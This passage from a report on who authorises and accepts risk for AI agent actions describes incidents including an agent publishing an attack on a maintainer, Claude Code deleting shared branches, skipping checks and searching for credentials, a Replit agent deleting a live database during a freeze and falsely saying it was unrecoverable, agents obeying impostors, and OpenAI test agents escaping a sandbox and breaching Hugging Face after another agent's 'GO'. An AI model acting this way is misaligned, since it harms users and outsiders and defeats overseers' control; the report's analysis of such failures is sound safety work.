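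This agent was unreliable even about simpler facts. In a later comment it wrote that its operator had advised it to stop wasting effort on arguments with maintainers, but also that it had deployed itself and given itself that advice. Shambaugh thought the comment confused and gave it little weight. According to the title of the agent's post, the whole dispute took place within two hours. Manita and Amari date the request to 9 February, two days before Shambaugh closed it, but Shambaugh, working from GitHub data, places it in a stretch of activity that began on the evening of Tuesday 10 February. GitHub's timestamp on the request is better evidence than any of these accounts, because GitHub created it at the time and the agent could not alter it.

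The same reasoning applies to an agent's instructions. The agent ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that keeps a description of the agent's personality in a file called SOUL.md, which the agent may edit. A copy from after the attack may therefore differ from the version in force when the agent wrote the post. The copy the agent published lacked the last several lines of the one its operator released. A company that wants to know what its refund agent's instructions were on a given day should keep dated copies where the agent can't change them.

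GitHub's log is limited too, because it covers public actions on GitHub and not the private messages between the operator and the agent. It shows that the account was active day and night for 59 hours and published the attack about eight hours into that period. Nobody could have done all of that by hand, but the log cannot rule out that a person sent the agent one instruction along the way.

### What came out about the operator

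Nobody claimed the agent for six days after the attack. Then its operator published an anonymous statement. The operator called the agent a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. The operator said it ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, and that they switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything it did. They said they sent it messages of five to ten words, such as "you respond, dont ask me", and denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. The statement includes the line "I did tell it what to say", but the operator probably left out a "not".

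Shambaugh weighed three explanations and gave his own odds for each.

| Explanation | Odds | Some of the evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wrote and published the attack without an instruction to do so | 75% | The 59 hours of activity; long posts in quick succession; the later apology; no further attacks |
| The operator ordered or approved it | 20% | The operator is anonymous, could have sent messages at any time and waited six days to come forward |
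| A person wrote it while posing as an agent | 5% | No one had seen an attack like this before, and people had posed as agents on a social network for AI agents |

These odds are Shambaugh's own judgement, and he was the target of the attack. He found small clues that support the first explanation. The operator's statement has spelling mistakes and curly apostrophes, while the agent's posts have straight apostrophes and read like typical AI text, so the two probably had different authors. But the operator could have invented the rest of the statement, including the personality file. That file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included an instruction not to "stand down", but no instruction to attack anyone. Shambaugh thinks the operator wrote some of its lines and the agent may have added others.

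Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, and the account's activity on GitHub stopped, but the operator's name remained unknown. According to Weiss's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, Shambaugh told an interviewer on 9 March that the only way to find the name would be to subpoena GitHub for an email address, then the email provider, and so on. The public evidence therefore identifies the account that published the attack and makes it likely that software wrote it, but does not show which model the software used or who ran it. The AI Incident Database's *MJ Rathbun* page lists the agent itself as the deployer.

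## The authoriser: how permission is given, passed on and exceeded

Knowing which system carried out an action does not establish whether anyone allowed it. The operator of the Matplotlib agent admitted running it but denied ordering the attack on Shambaugh, and both statements may be true. Similarly, the kettle company may be able to prove from its log that its agent refunded a customer $90, but any permission for that refund came earlier, probably in several pieces.

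### From a goal to a single step

The shop's manager gives the refund agent the goal of clearing the backlog of claims by Friday. Under limits the company has already set, the agent may refund up to $100 per claim and may read order records but not change them. The agent works out the steps itself, such as opening 300 emails, matching them to orders and paying the claims that pass its checks. The payment system then accepts or rejects each request. An auditor asking who authorised a particular refund could be pointed to the manager's message, the company's limit, the agent's plan or the payment system's acceptance.

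Only the manager and the company gave permission. If the agent closes 80 old claims without reading them, it is pursuing the manager's goal in a way she never allowed. She could have forbidden that, but nobody can list every bad way to clear a backlog.

The AI company Anthropic keeps a log of such cases involving its coding agent, Claude Code, and its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples adapted from that log. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of the code), and it set about deleting branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only the local copies. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else. When a check stopped a software release, the agent tried again with an option that skipped the check.

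Anthropic's rule for the software that reviews Claude Code's actions is that anything the agent chooses on its own is unauthorised until the user says otherwise. The rule would make the agent useless if it applied to every step, so Anthropic exempts reading files and editing files within the project, where users can review the changes later. A person who delegates work makes a similar distinction. The manager would expect the agent to open emails without asking, but not to discard claims.

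Access is a poor guide to permission. The log also records an agent that, after failing to log in partway through a task, began searching configuration files for other credentials. Any working credential would have let the agent in, but the owner might have issued it for a different purpose.

Permission can also grow when an agent passes work on. If the refund agent tells a sub-agent to close old claims, the sub-agent receives that message where a user's request would normally be, so the task looks fully authorised. Anthropic's software therefore checks the instruction at the handover, while it can still compare the instruction with what the user wrote.

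### Authority in agency law

Lawyers have long dealt with delegates who exceed their instructions. In agency law, an agent is a person or organisation that acts on behalf of another, the principal. Actual authority, apparent authority and ratification are each grounds for treating the agent's act as the principal's.

A clerk has actual authority to take an action if she reasonably believes, from what her employer has said or done, that the employer wants her to take it. This authority covers express orders and the steps reasonably needed to carry them out. A clerk told to clear a backlog of claims can reasonably assume that she may write to customers for missing receipts, but not that she may discard their claims.

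This test is hard to apply to software because it depends on a belief. A court could avoid the problem by asking what a reasonable person would have understood from the same instructions. That would work for the unread claims, but less well for a mistake that no person would make, because the court could find that the act was unauthorised without learning how the instructions could have prevented it.

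Apparent authority protects outsiders who reasonably believe, because of something the principal did, that an agent has authority. Suppose the manager privately lowers a clerk's limit to $50 but leaves her in charge of the refund desk. If she promises a customer $80, the customer can probably hold the shop to the promise. Because the test concerns the principal's conduct and the customer's belief, it applies to software more easily than the test for actual authority does. A company that puts a refund agent on its website under its own name gives customers a reason to rely on the agent, so it may have to honour a refund that nobody in the company permitted. A customer who tricked the agent with hidden text would have no such reason to rely on it.

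A principal ratifies an unauthorised act by accepting it afterwards, and the law then treats the act largely as if it had been authorised from the start. The principal must know the important facts and cannot keep the profitable part while rejecting the rest. When an AI agent has acted, the knowledge requirement is the practical obstacle. A director who signs a monthly total of 20,000 refunds has not learned about the 80 unread claims, so his signature should not count as approval of closing them. If he reads about them and leaves them closed, he has adopted the decision. An accurate record would still give the date he did so, because later approval doesn't show that anyone had given permission at the time.

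All three doctrines face the formal objection that software cannot be a legal agent. The American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential 2006 summary of US law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, incapable of being agents or principals. On that view, the refund agent is a tool of the company, like a till. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, lets automated systems form contracts even when no person reviewed the terms. If the software is a tool, a customer does not have to prove that it had authority, but the company cannot claim compensation from it, as it might from a clerk who exceeded her instructions.

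The doctrines still help an organisation ask what its agent's instructions reasonably covered, what outsiders had reason to believe, and who accepted the result once they knew the facts.

### Permission that a machine can check

A payment system cannot enforce a limit that exists only in the manager's message. It needs the limit in a form it can read. Besides naming the person and the agent, an OAuth token can carry a "scope", which lists the kinds of request it allows. A scope such as "refunds:create" would let the agent issue refunds but not change customers' addresses. Scopes of this kind usually say nothing about the amount. An extension from 2023, Rich Authorization Requests, allows more detailed terms, and the kettle company could use it to define a permission like this:

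```
{
  "type": "refund",
  "actions": ["create"],
  "order": "K-20418",
  "max_amount": { "currency": "USD", "amount": "100.00" }
}
```

If the payment system enforces these terms, it will block a $5,000 payment even if the model fails to follow its instructions, but the system cannot check whether the kettle was faulty. The terms also apply to one order at a time, so a company that accepts every refund within them still has to consider its total exposure.

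Credentials can also expire. A token that lasts ten minutes is of little use to someone who steals it the next day. Expiry can also force a person to reconsider the permission, but only if a person has to renew the credential. A server that automatically issues a new token every ten minutes can keep a forgotten permission in force for years.

When an agent makes a purchase, the seller also has to trust a permission given by a stranger. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, uses mandates, which are permissions that the customer signs with a cryptographic key. If she is present when her shopping agent finds a kettle, she signs the exact basket and price. If she won't be present, she can sign conditions in advance, such as a maximum of $60 and a deadline of Friday, and the agent may buy a kettle within those conditions. The signature lets the seller confirm that nobody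 has altered the terms.

A user's signature on a basket is good evidence that she permitted that purchase. If she signs a set of conditions instead, she permits any purchase that meets them and lets the agent choose. The agent could then buy a $59 kettle with the wrong plug, which she would have refused, and still be within the mandate. Neither signature proves that she read what she signed, and approval prompts have the same weakness.

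### What a click on "approve" proves

When an agent asks before each risky step, the log records who approved which action and when. Anthropic's own figures suggest that this record may be weak evidence that the person considered the action. Its account of building auto mode reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, August 2026) put the figure at 97%.

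A high approval rate proves little by itself, because most of the commands are safe and a careful reviewer would approve them too. The same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code showed them before starting work. People may reject a plan because they want a better one, not because it is dangerous, but the rejections at least suggest that they read the plans.

Anthropic also reports a direct test. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. (Approving it did nothing.) Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a second AI model reviews the agent's actions. The published totals imply this split:

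| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Anthropic sells the product and published the figures to justify a change to it. The testers were not working on their own projects and risked nothing, so a developer whose company's data was at stake might read more carefully. Even so, the decline over a session is what we would expect if people approve out of habit.

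According to Anthropic, 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. A user who clicks "don't ask again" permits commands they have never seen.

An approval entry shows that a person had the chance to refuse. To show that she made a decision, a company would need further evidence, such as what information the prompt contained, how many other prompts she had answered that day and whether she had ever refused one.

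When a model replaces the person as reviewer, the difference between approving a goal and approving a means matters again. The reviewing model in auto mode sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot persuade it to approve an action. In tests on 52 real cases of an agent overstepping, the reviewing model missed 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed code change, has not agreed to overwrite the project's shared history.

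When the reviewing model allows a step, the Authoriser is whoever chose auto mode, and no person has approved the individual step. The permission applies within rules that Anthropic supplied and the user or an administrator may have changed. In August 2026 Anthropic began making auto mode the default on several plans, so some users now permit a whole class of actions by leaving the setting unchanged. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

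### Goals that leave the method open

The manager might also prefer not to know how the agent reaches her goal. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) tested whether the way people instruct a machine affects how much cheating they request.

In the first study, 597 participants saw the results of ten die rolls in private. They earned one cent for each point reported, so reporting a six when the die showed a two earned them an extra four cents. Some reported the rolls themselves, and the others delegated the reporting to a machine. The researchers varied how those participants gave the machine instructions.

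| How participants reported or gave instructions | Honest participants |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | About 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each of the six results | About 75% |
| Chose example data to train the machine | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

To cheat, a participant who wrote rules had to tell the machine, for example, to report a six when the die showed a two. A participant who turned the dial towards profit got dishonest reports without having to describe them. Köbis and colleagues argue that this makes cheating morally easier, because people can avoid seeing themselves as dishonest. In a second study, 801 participants could choose to report for themselves. About half delegated, and their honesty rates were very similar.

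The 15% figure depends on a strict definition of honesty. Only one end of the dial counted as honest, and all five settings between the two ends counted as partial cheating, even the one a single notch from honest. But the main results held when the researchers used the reported rolls instead of these categories.

Most AI agents take instructions in ordinary language, and the effect was much weaker with instructions of that kind. When 390 other participants wrote instructions in their own words, about 25% asked for cheating, according to the writers' own descriptions of what they had written. That was close to the rate for explicit rules. There was no evidence that people asked machines to cheat more than they asked other people. The danger for the kettle company therefore depends on what the manager writes. "Pay only claims with a matching order" resembles the rules in the experiment, while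 "keep refund costs as low as possible" resembles the dial.

About half of the human agents refused requests for full cheating, although they would have earned more by complying. Köbis and colleagues passed such requests to four language models, which complied more often: Llama 3.3 with 79% of them, and GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 98%. All four models are now old, so these percentages are weak evidence about current agents. The most effective remedy was to add an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of the user's instructions, but someone has to anticipate the misconduct to write the ban.

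A clerk who can refuse an instruction is a check on her manager, and a company loses that check when it gives the work to software that complies. A vague goal also makes it harder to show that an agent exceeded its permission. If the refund agent rejects honest claims to keep costs down, it may have exceeded the manager's stated instructions while still doing what she wanted.

### Instructions from someone other than the owner

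An agent with email and chat accounts receives instructions from many people who have no authority over it. To study what happens then, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, set up agents with OpenClaw, the software behind the Matplotlib agent, and gave them email, Discord chat and wide control over their own virtual machines. Each agent had an owner, who configured it and controlled its permissions. For two weeks, 20 AI researchers tried to make the agents misbehave.

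The agents did most of what strangers asked as long as it looked harmless. One researcher invented an urgent problem and asked an agent named Ash for a list of recent emails. Ash returned 124 records, most of them unrelated to the researcher, and later the text of nine emails. Another agent refused to reveal a social security number but forwarded the complete email that contained it. Both agents responded to how harmful the request looked, without establishing whether the person was entitled to make it.

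In another test, a researcher who did not own Ash sent it a secret and then asked it to delete the email. Ash had no tool for deleting a single message, so it proposed resetting its whole email account, asked her to confirm and then reset it. The owner had to reinstall the email software, and the secret was still in the mailbox on the provider's server. Ash asked for approval before a drastic step, as a careful agent should, but it should have asked its owner instead of the researcher.

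When a researcher changed a Discord display name to match the owner's, Ash noticed that the user ID was different and refused to cooperate. The researcher then opened a new private channel, where Ash had no record of the earlier conversation. Ash accepted the false name there, deleted the files that held its memory and instructions, and let the impostor reassign administrative access. Shapira and colleagues suggest storing the owner's permanent ID in the agent's instructions, though other services may not offer an equally stable identifier. Agency law would not help the impostor, since the owner had done nothing to suggest that this person spoke for him.

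Permission can also change after an agent has accepted it. A researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the chat server and to keep a link to it in its memory. The researcher, who could still edit the document, then added "holidays" on which agents had to behave in particular ways. Ash followed the new rules and tried to get other agents to shut down, although nobody had asked the owner about either version of the document.

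Shapira and colleagues trace these failures partly to how language models work. A model receives its owner's orders, a stranger's message and the contents of a web page as text in the same stream, and cannot reliably authenticate any of it. An email telling the refund agent that the manager has approved a $5,000 payment therefore looks much like an approval from the manager. The company needs a check outside the model, such as a payment system that accepts approvals only from the manager's own account.

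The study shows that these failures can happen but doesn't measure how often they do. The agents also had unusually broad access. Some of them resisted. One refused to move a file that another agent moved for the same researcher. Two others rejected an email from a stranger who claimed to be their real owner and said that an impostor had taken over his accounts. They confirmed their suspicion by messaging the owner's Discord account, but this check was unreliable because the impostor would have controlled that account if the stranger's story had been true.

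### A code freeze that existed only in words

In July 2025, an AI agent deleted data after the person with authority to instruct it had told it to change nothing. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an application with an agent from Replit, whose service writes and runs code. He declared a code freeze, an instruction to leave the software as it was. During the freeze, the agent deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

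According to Lemkin, the agent then told him he could not restore the data. He tried anyway, and the restoration worked. The agent also wrote that it had "panicked", which is no better evidence of the cause than the explanations the Matplotlib agent published.

Lemkin had withdrawn permission, which would have ended a clerk's actual authority as soon as she heard the order. The agent received the order as text, but its access to the database stayed the same, so its next command still worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would separate development databases from production ones. He also promised a mode for planning with the agent without letting it change code. Both measures restrict what the agent can do, so they work even if it ignores an instruction.

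No one authorised the deletion. Lemkin had chosen to use the agent and Replit had given it access to live data, but neither had given it permission to erase the records. In such a case, an action record should leave the Authoriser blank. Naming Lemkin just because the agent worked for him would wrongly make him the source of a mistake that harmed him.

### A user's permission and a website's refusal

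An agent may have its user's full permission to act on a website but not the website owner's. The AI company Perplexity makes a browser, Comet, whose Assistant can log in to a user's Amazon account and place orders. Amazon told Perplexity to stop and sued it in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1986 federal anti-hacking law, and a similar Californian law.

A customer can let the Assistant use her password and card, but it is less clear that she can let it into Amazon's computers after Amazon has refused. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, considered a similar conflict in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), where a company used Facebook members' accounts with their consent. The court held that this consent was no longer enough once Facebook had sent the company a letter telling it to stop. Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Vacates CFAA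 Injunction Against Perplexity's Comet AI Agent* explains that a district judge extended this approach to AI agents in March 2026 and temporarily barred Perplexity's agent from Amazon.

The Ninth Circuit lifted the ban on 4 August. Its decision in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (2026) depended on who had "accessed" Amazon's computers, and the panel concluded that the user had, with the Assistant's help. It did not settle whose permission should prevail. According to Mondaq's *Web Scraping Digest*, Comet runs on the user's computer, and the Assistant sends screenshots of what the browser displays to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. Perplexity's servers never communicate directly with Amazon's. The statute applies to "whoever" gains access, and the court called the Assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", in a passage that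 the law firm ZwillGen quotes.

Amazon had argued that Perplexity was responsible for the Assistant's actions because its servers directed them. At the hearing, Judge Eric Tung described a similar possibility, in which the user gives Perplexity a key and Perplexity goes in. He added that much of the case depended on "the proper analogy", according to Stockopedia. The panel also relied on the rule that courts should read unclear criminal laws in the defendant's favour, and worried that a broad reading could expose ordinary users to prosecution.

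In this report's terms, the Assistant was the Actor and the customer was its Authoriser, but the court treated the customer as the one who acted because it was applying a law about persons. That conclusion depends on how Comet works. The facts would be different for an agent that logged in to Amazon from its developer's own servers, and the court limited its decision to the record before it.

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, but the court left the ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, 2026, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*). Amazon continued with an amended lawsuit in the district court. At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about the conduct of Perplexity's employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). In the latest ruling, reported on 1 December,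 the judge cut part of the lawsuit but let the claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed, though Amazon still has to prove them (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*).

Amazon's refusal still has some effect in the meantime. Mondaq notes that platforms may use their terms of service and technical barriers to control agents. A shop that forbids agents may therefore block a customer's agent or enforce its terms against her, even if neither she nor the agent's developer has broken an anti-hacking law.

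## The risk-acceptor: who decides that the remaining risk is tolerable

The Risk-acceptor decides whether the damage a faulty agent could still do is tolerable. This decision is separate from permission, since a shopper can let her agent buy a kettle, and a shop can refuse the agent access, without either considering that damage. Companies often accept the risk by default, when they switch a system on and nobody objects. US government agencies have to accept it in writing, under rules that set out who signs, what the signature covers, whether the signer can delegate the decision, and when the acceptance lapses.

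### Signed acceptance in US government rules

A federal agency needs an official's approval before it uses a computer system. Under NIST's *Special Publication 800-37, Revision 2* (2018), staff choose and install safeguards, an assessor tests them, and an authorizing official receives the results, including a list of the remaining weaknesses. NIST's *authorizing official* glossary entry defines this official as someone with the authority to take formal responsibility for running the system at an acceptable level of risk. Under NIST's companion guidance, reproduced in CSF Tools' *CA-6*, the official oversees the system's budget or is responsible for the work the system supports. That official can find money for more safeguards or refuse to sign.

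The official may appoint a representative to do the preparation, but the representative cannot make the decision or sign it. The official can also set a date on which the authorisation ends. AppViewX's *ATD authorization termination date* notes that an organisation may drop that date if its monitoring keeps the official well enough informed. When a new official takes over, she has to review the documents and sign for herself, because her predecessor's signature does not show that she accepts the risk.

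The US military also requires a more senior person to sign for a larger risk. Its safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, grades each hazard by how severe an accident would be and how likely it is. A separate Defense Department instruction sets out who may accept the risk at each grade, according to AcqNotes, a defence procurement reference site.

| Level of risk | Who may accept it |
|---|---|
| High | The procurement chief of a military service or other defence component |
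| Serious | The executive in charge of a group of programmes |
| Medium or low | The manager of the programme |

These officials must accept the risk before the programme exposes people, equipment or the environment to it. A signature covers a particular version of the system, used in a particular way. AcqNotes' *Element 7 Accept Risk and Document* quotes two further rules from the standard. A representative of the users must formally agree before anyone accepts a serious or high risk. If accidents or experience show that a risk is higher or lower than people thought, someone with the right authority must accept the revised risk.

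Under the standard, if a team has not completed the safety work that the most critical software requires, the programme must treat that software's contribution to the risk as high. The decision to accept the risk then goes to a more senior person. In many companies, when tests are missing, nobody senior hears about the danger because nobody has measured it.

The White House Office of Management and Budget's Memorandum M-25-21 (April 2025) requires formal risk acceptance for "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. An agent that decided benefit claims would probably qualify, unlike one that issued refunds for kettles. Before using high-impact AI, an agency must test it and write an impact assessment. The assessment includes an independent review, plans for reassessment and the signature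 of the person who accepts the risk.

The agency's Chief AI Officer may waive a requirement for a particular system, but must first determine in writing that compliance would increase the overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical work. The officer can later revoke the waiver. The memorandum does not require more senior officials to sign for larger risks, as the military does, so an agency needs its own rules to stop a junior official from accepting a very large risk.

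A signature identifies someone whom an investigator can ask about the decision, even though it does not prove that the signer understood the risk. Similarly, a click on "approve" does not prove that a clerk read the request.

### A £200 limit and a £2 million loss

Suppose a British shop has an agent that makes 10,000 refunds a month. The shop's manager has set a limit of £200 for each refund. About 0.5% of refunds are wrong, and the average refund, right or wrong, is £80. (All these figures are invented.)

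| Event | Calculation | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary errors in one month | 10,000 × 0.5% × £80 | £4,000 |
| A fault that sends £200 to the wrong person every time for a month | 10,000 × £200 | £2,000,000 |

The larger loss is 500 times the smaller one, even though every payment is within the manager's limit. The loss could exceed £2 million, because a fault might also make the agent send refunds that nobody had claimed.

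If the chance of such a fault is 1 in 500 each month, its expected cost is £4,000 a month, the same as that of the ordinary errors. But a shop with £1 million in the bank can survive the ordinary errors for years, while a single month with the fault would ruin it. Whoever accepts the risk therefore needs to know both the average loss and the worst plausible one, and needs the authority to put that much of the shop's money at risk.

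The manager who set the £200 limit has not accepted the £2 million risk, and she may not be allowed to risk more than a few thousand pounds. If the directors had seen the £2 million figure and left the agent switched on, it would be reasonable to say the shop had accepted that risk. If nobody had worked out the figure, the shop was running the risk without having accepted it.

The directors can also reduce the risk before deciding whether to accept it. Halving the limit to £100 would halve the worst loss but would also send many honest claims to a person. A cap on the day's total may work better. On a normal day the agent makes about 333 refunds, worth about £27,000. If the payment system stops the agent at £40,000 until a person restarts it, a fault that turns every refund into a £200 mistake will trigger the stop after 200 refunds.

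A smaller fault could add about £13,000 a day to the normal total without reaching the cap and stopping the agent. Over a month, that would cost about £400,000, so the shop would also need to check a sample of refunds each week.

A useful acceptance would record these conditions. For example, the finance director might accept a loss of up to £100,000 from any one fault until 31 March, provided the cap stays in place, someone checks 200 refunds every week, and the shop does not change the model. If the shop drops any condition, it needs a new decision.

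### Risk to people who never agreed

The directors may risk the shop's own money, but it is less clear that they may accept a risk to its customers or to strangers a faulty agent might harm.

In the NIST guidance that CSF Tools reproduces, an authorizing official explicitly accepts risk to individuals, other organisations and the nation, as well as to the agency itself. A federal agency has some claim to accept risk on others' behalf, because Congress gives it its tasks and can question its officials. A company has no comparable mandate. The military's rule about user representatives gives some of the people at risk a say, but a representative of the soldiers who will use a weapon does not speak for a family living near the test range.

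Requiring consent from everyone at risk would go too far, since it would rule out ordinary driving, which endangers pedestrians. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argued in 2003 that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable only if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Road traffic may pass this test, since most pedestrians also benefit from vehicles and the law requires drivers to take care. The test is hard to apply when people disagree about who benefits, as they often do about AI.

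When a company's officer signs to accept a risk to outsiders, the signature records who decided to impose that risk. It cannot replace the outsiders' consent, and they keep any claim they would have had if the officer had not signed.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well an AI model can attack vulnerable software. OpenAI ran the agents in a sandbox, a computing environment that was supposed to isolate them from the internet and from one another.

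OpenAI had authorised attacks on the test's own targets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that each agent was instructed to use only one specified weakness and warned that other approaches would fail the task. Two of the three investigators work for the research organisation METR, and the third, from Redwood Research, was on contract to it. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) points out that OpenAI's own report does not include the exact prompt.

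About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Some recognised that they were going beyond their task. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that hesitated because its instructions did not cover an outside company's systems. Another agent then posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the hesitant agent treated this as authorisation and continued. The agent that posted the message had no authority to give, so the Authoriser field in an action record of the attack would be blank.

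OpenAI set the test conditions. It explains in its technical report that it switched off the filters its products use to block dangerous cyber activity, to measure the models' full abilities. It gave some agents far more computing time for reasoning than its customers get. The tests included 198 tasks that none of its models had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. Of the tasks that agents discussed with one another, 93% were among these 198. The agent most involved in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent.

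OpenAI removed the filters to measure the models' full abilities, but that does not explain the lack of monitoring. OpenAI already had software that read models' reasoning for signs of misconduct, and could have run it on these evaluations without making them easier or harder, but did not. OpenAI later estimated that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Someone may have judged it safe to run the test unmonitored, or the question may never have come up.

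OpenAI had several occasions to reconsider the risk before the attack. The dates below come from its two accounts.

| Date in 2026 | What happened at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and noticed forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | After a security alert, responders traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run. On-call staff advised that OpenAI did not need to stop it |
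| 5–6 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service. They rebuilt the service and blocked the weaknesses they had found |
| 7 July | OpenAI restarted its cyber evaluations |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led OpenAI to discover its agents' part in the attack |

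By 27 June the risk had changed since OpenAI designed the sandbox. Under the military's rule, a person with enough authority would have had to accept the revised risk or stop the test. Advice from on-call staff that a run could continue would count as acceptance only if the company had given those staff the power to accept risks to outsiders. According to OpenAI, responders had identified the message board in June, but the leaders who handled the July outage, and who might have needed this information, did not know about the board or understand how much the agents' communication mattered.

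The restart on 7 July is the clearest point at which someone should have accepted the remaining risk. OpenAI gives the date and describes the repairs, but does not name a person or office that approved it. Three explanations fit the public account. Someone may have formally accepted the risk without OpenAI mentioning it. Someone may have accepted a smaller risk, such as another outage, without considering an attack on another company. Or the engineers may have finished the repairs and carried on without anyone making a separate decision.

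OpenAI promises to "clarify decision rights" for pausing activity, isolating systems and approving restoration, which suggests that its rules were unclear. In June, the test continued because nobody thought it necessary to stop. OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity behind the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

The independent investigation was not designed to establish who accepted the risk. Wijk and colleagues agreed with OpenAI on seven questions, including which models were involved, their instructions, their reasoning and their collaboration. None was about who had approved the test or its restart. The scope also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but the investigators state that it removed nothing important to their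 conclusions, apart from redactions they point out.

Hugging Face bore much of the harm. The agents ran commands on 41 of its production servers, took login credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal, and used an account belonging to a customer of a company that OpenAI does not name. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data or on its products. Neither report suggests that Hugging Face or the affected customers had agreed to be exposed to the test.

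OpenAI can fairly say that it had tested the sandbox and that the agents escaped through weaknesses nobody knew about. Its tests also help it design safeguards that may benefit Hugging Face and everyone else. But OpenAI could have foreseen another escape without foreseeing the particular weakness, since agents had already got out in May and June. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings or failed to act on them. In its technical report, OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, though in its blog post on the same day it wrote "should have".

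### Accepting responsibility in advance

If OpenAI had named an executive to answer for whatever its agents did, it would at least have been clear whom to question. Champagne and Tonkens proposed such an arrangement for autonomous weapons, in response to Sparrow's argument that nobody could justly be held responsible for the deaths these weapons cause.

Champagne and Tonkens propose "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of high enough standing agrees in advance to take responsibility for what the machines do, including acts that the person neither ordered nor could have predicted. In exchange, the person enjoys the prestige of the office. The agreement is the only link between the person and the harm. Champagne and Tonkens think this is enough, because people can become responsible by agreement even without a causal connection.

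The blank-cheque proposal goes further than risk acceptance. An authorizing official judges that a described risk is tolerable and takes responsibility for that judgement, so the official can answer a critic by showing that the judgement was careful. Someone who signs a blank cheque promises to take the blame and punishment for harms that nobody described, and cannot use that defence.

In *Can We Bridge AI's Responsibility Gap at Will?* (2022), Kiener rejects this part of the proposal but keeps the idea that a person can choose to take responsibility. He compares this to consent. A patient makes an operation permissible by agreeing to it, and a person can similarly become answerable for an AI system's harm by declaring that she takes responsibility. She takes on a duty to answer to the people harmed, but not liability to punishment. She can make the declaration before or after the harm occurs.

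Suppose that, in the refund example, an unforeseeable error sends 10,000 customers' money to strangers. On Champagne and Tonkens's view, the finance director would deserve blame because he had agreed to bear it. On Kiener's view, he would owe the customers an explanation, but would deserve blame only if he had been at fault.

One objection is that a company could use either arrangement to create a scapegoat. It could pay someone a high salary to be "responsible officer for AI" without any power over the agents, then dismiss that person after an accident. The officer would have agreed to be a moral crumple zone, and the people who chose the risk would keep their jobs. They might even take more risks, since someone else had agreed to bear the consequences.

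Champagne and Tonkens can reply that their candidate must have high standing, so a powerless employee would be unsuitable. But someone with high standing, such as a retired general on a company's board, may still lack the control needed to stop a test. Kiener's version limits the injustice because it does not punish the volunteer, but a volunteer who knows nothing about the system can offer the victims little more than sympathy.

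The government rules protect better against scapegoating. The authorizing official sees the test results before signing, can refuse to sign, and has a say over the budget or the work. A company that didn't want its signatory to be a scapegoat could require the same, and check whether that person had ever refused or delayed anything. Champagne and Tonkens's idea would then be a useful addition, because the person who accepted the risk would also have promised to face the people harmed if the judgement turned out badly.

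### Contracts and insurance

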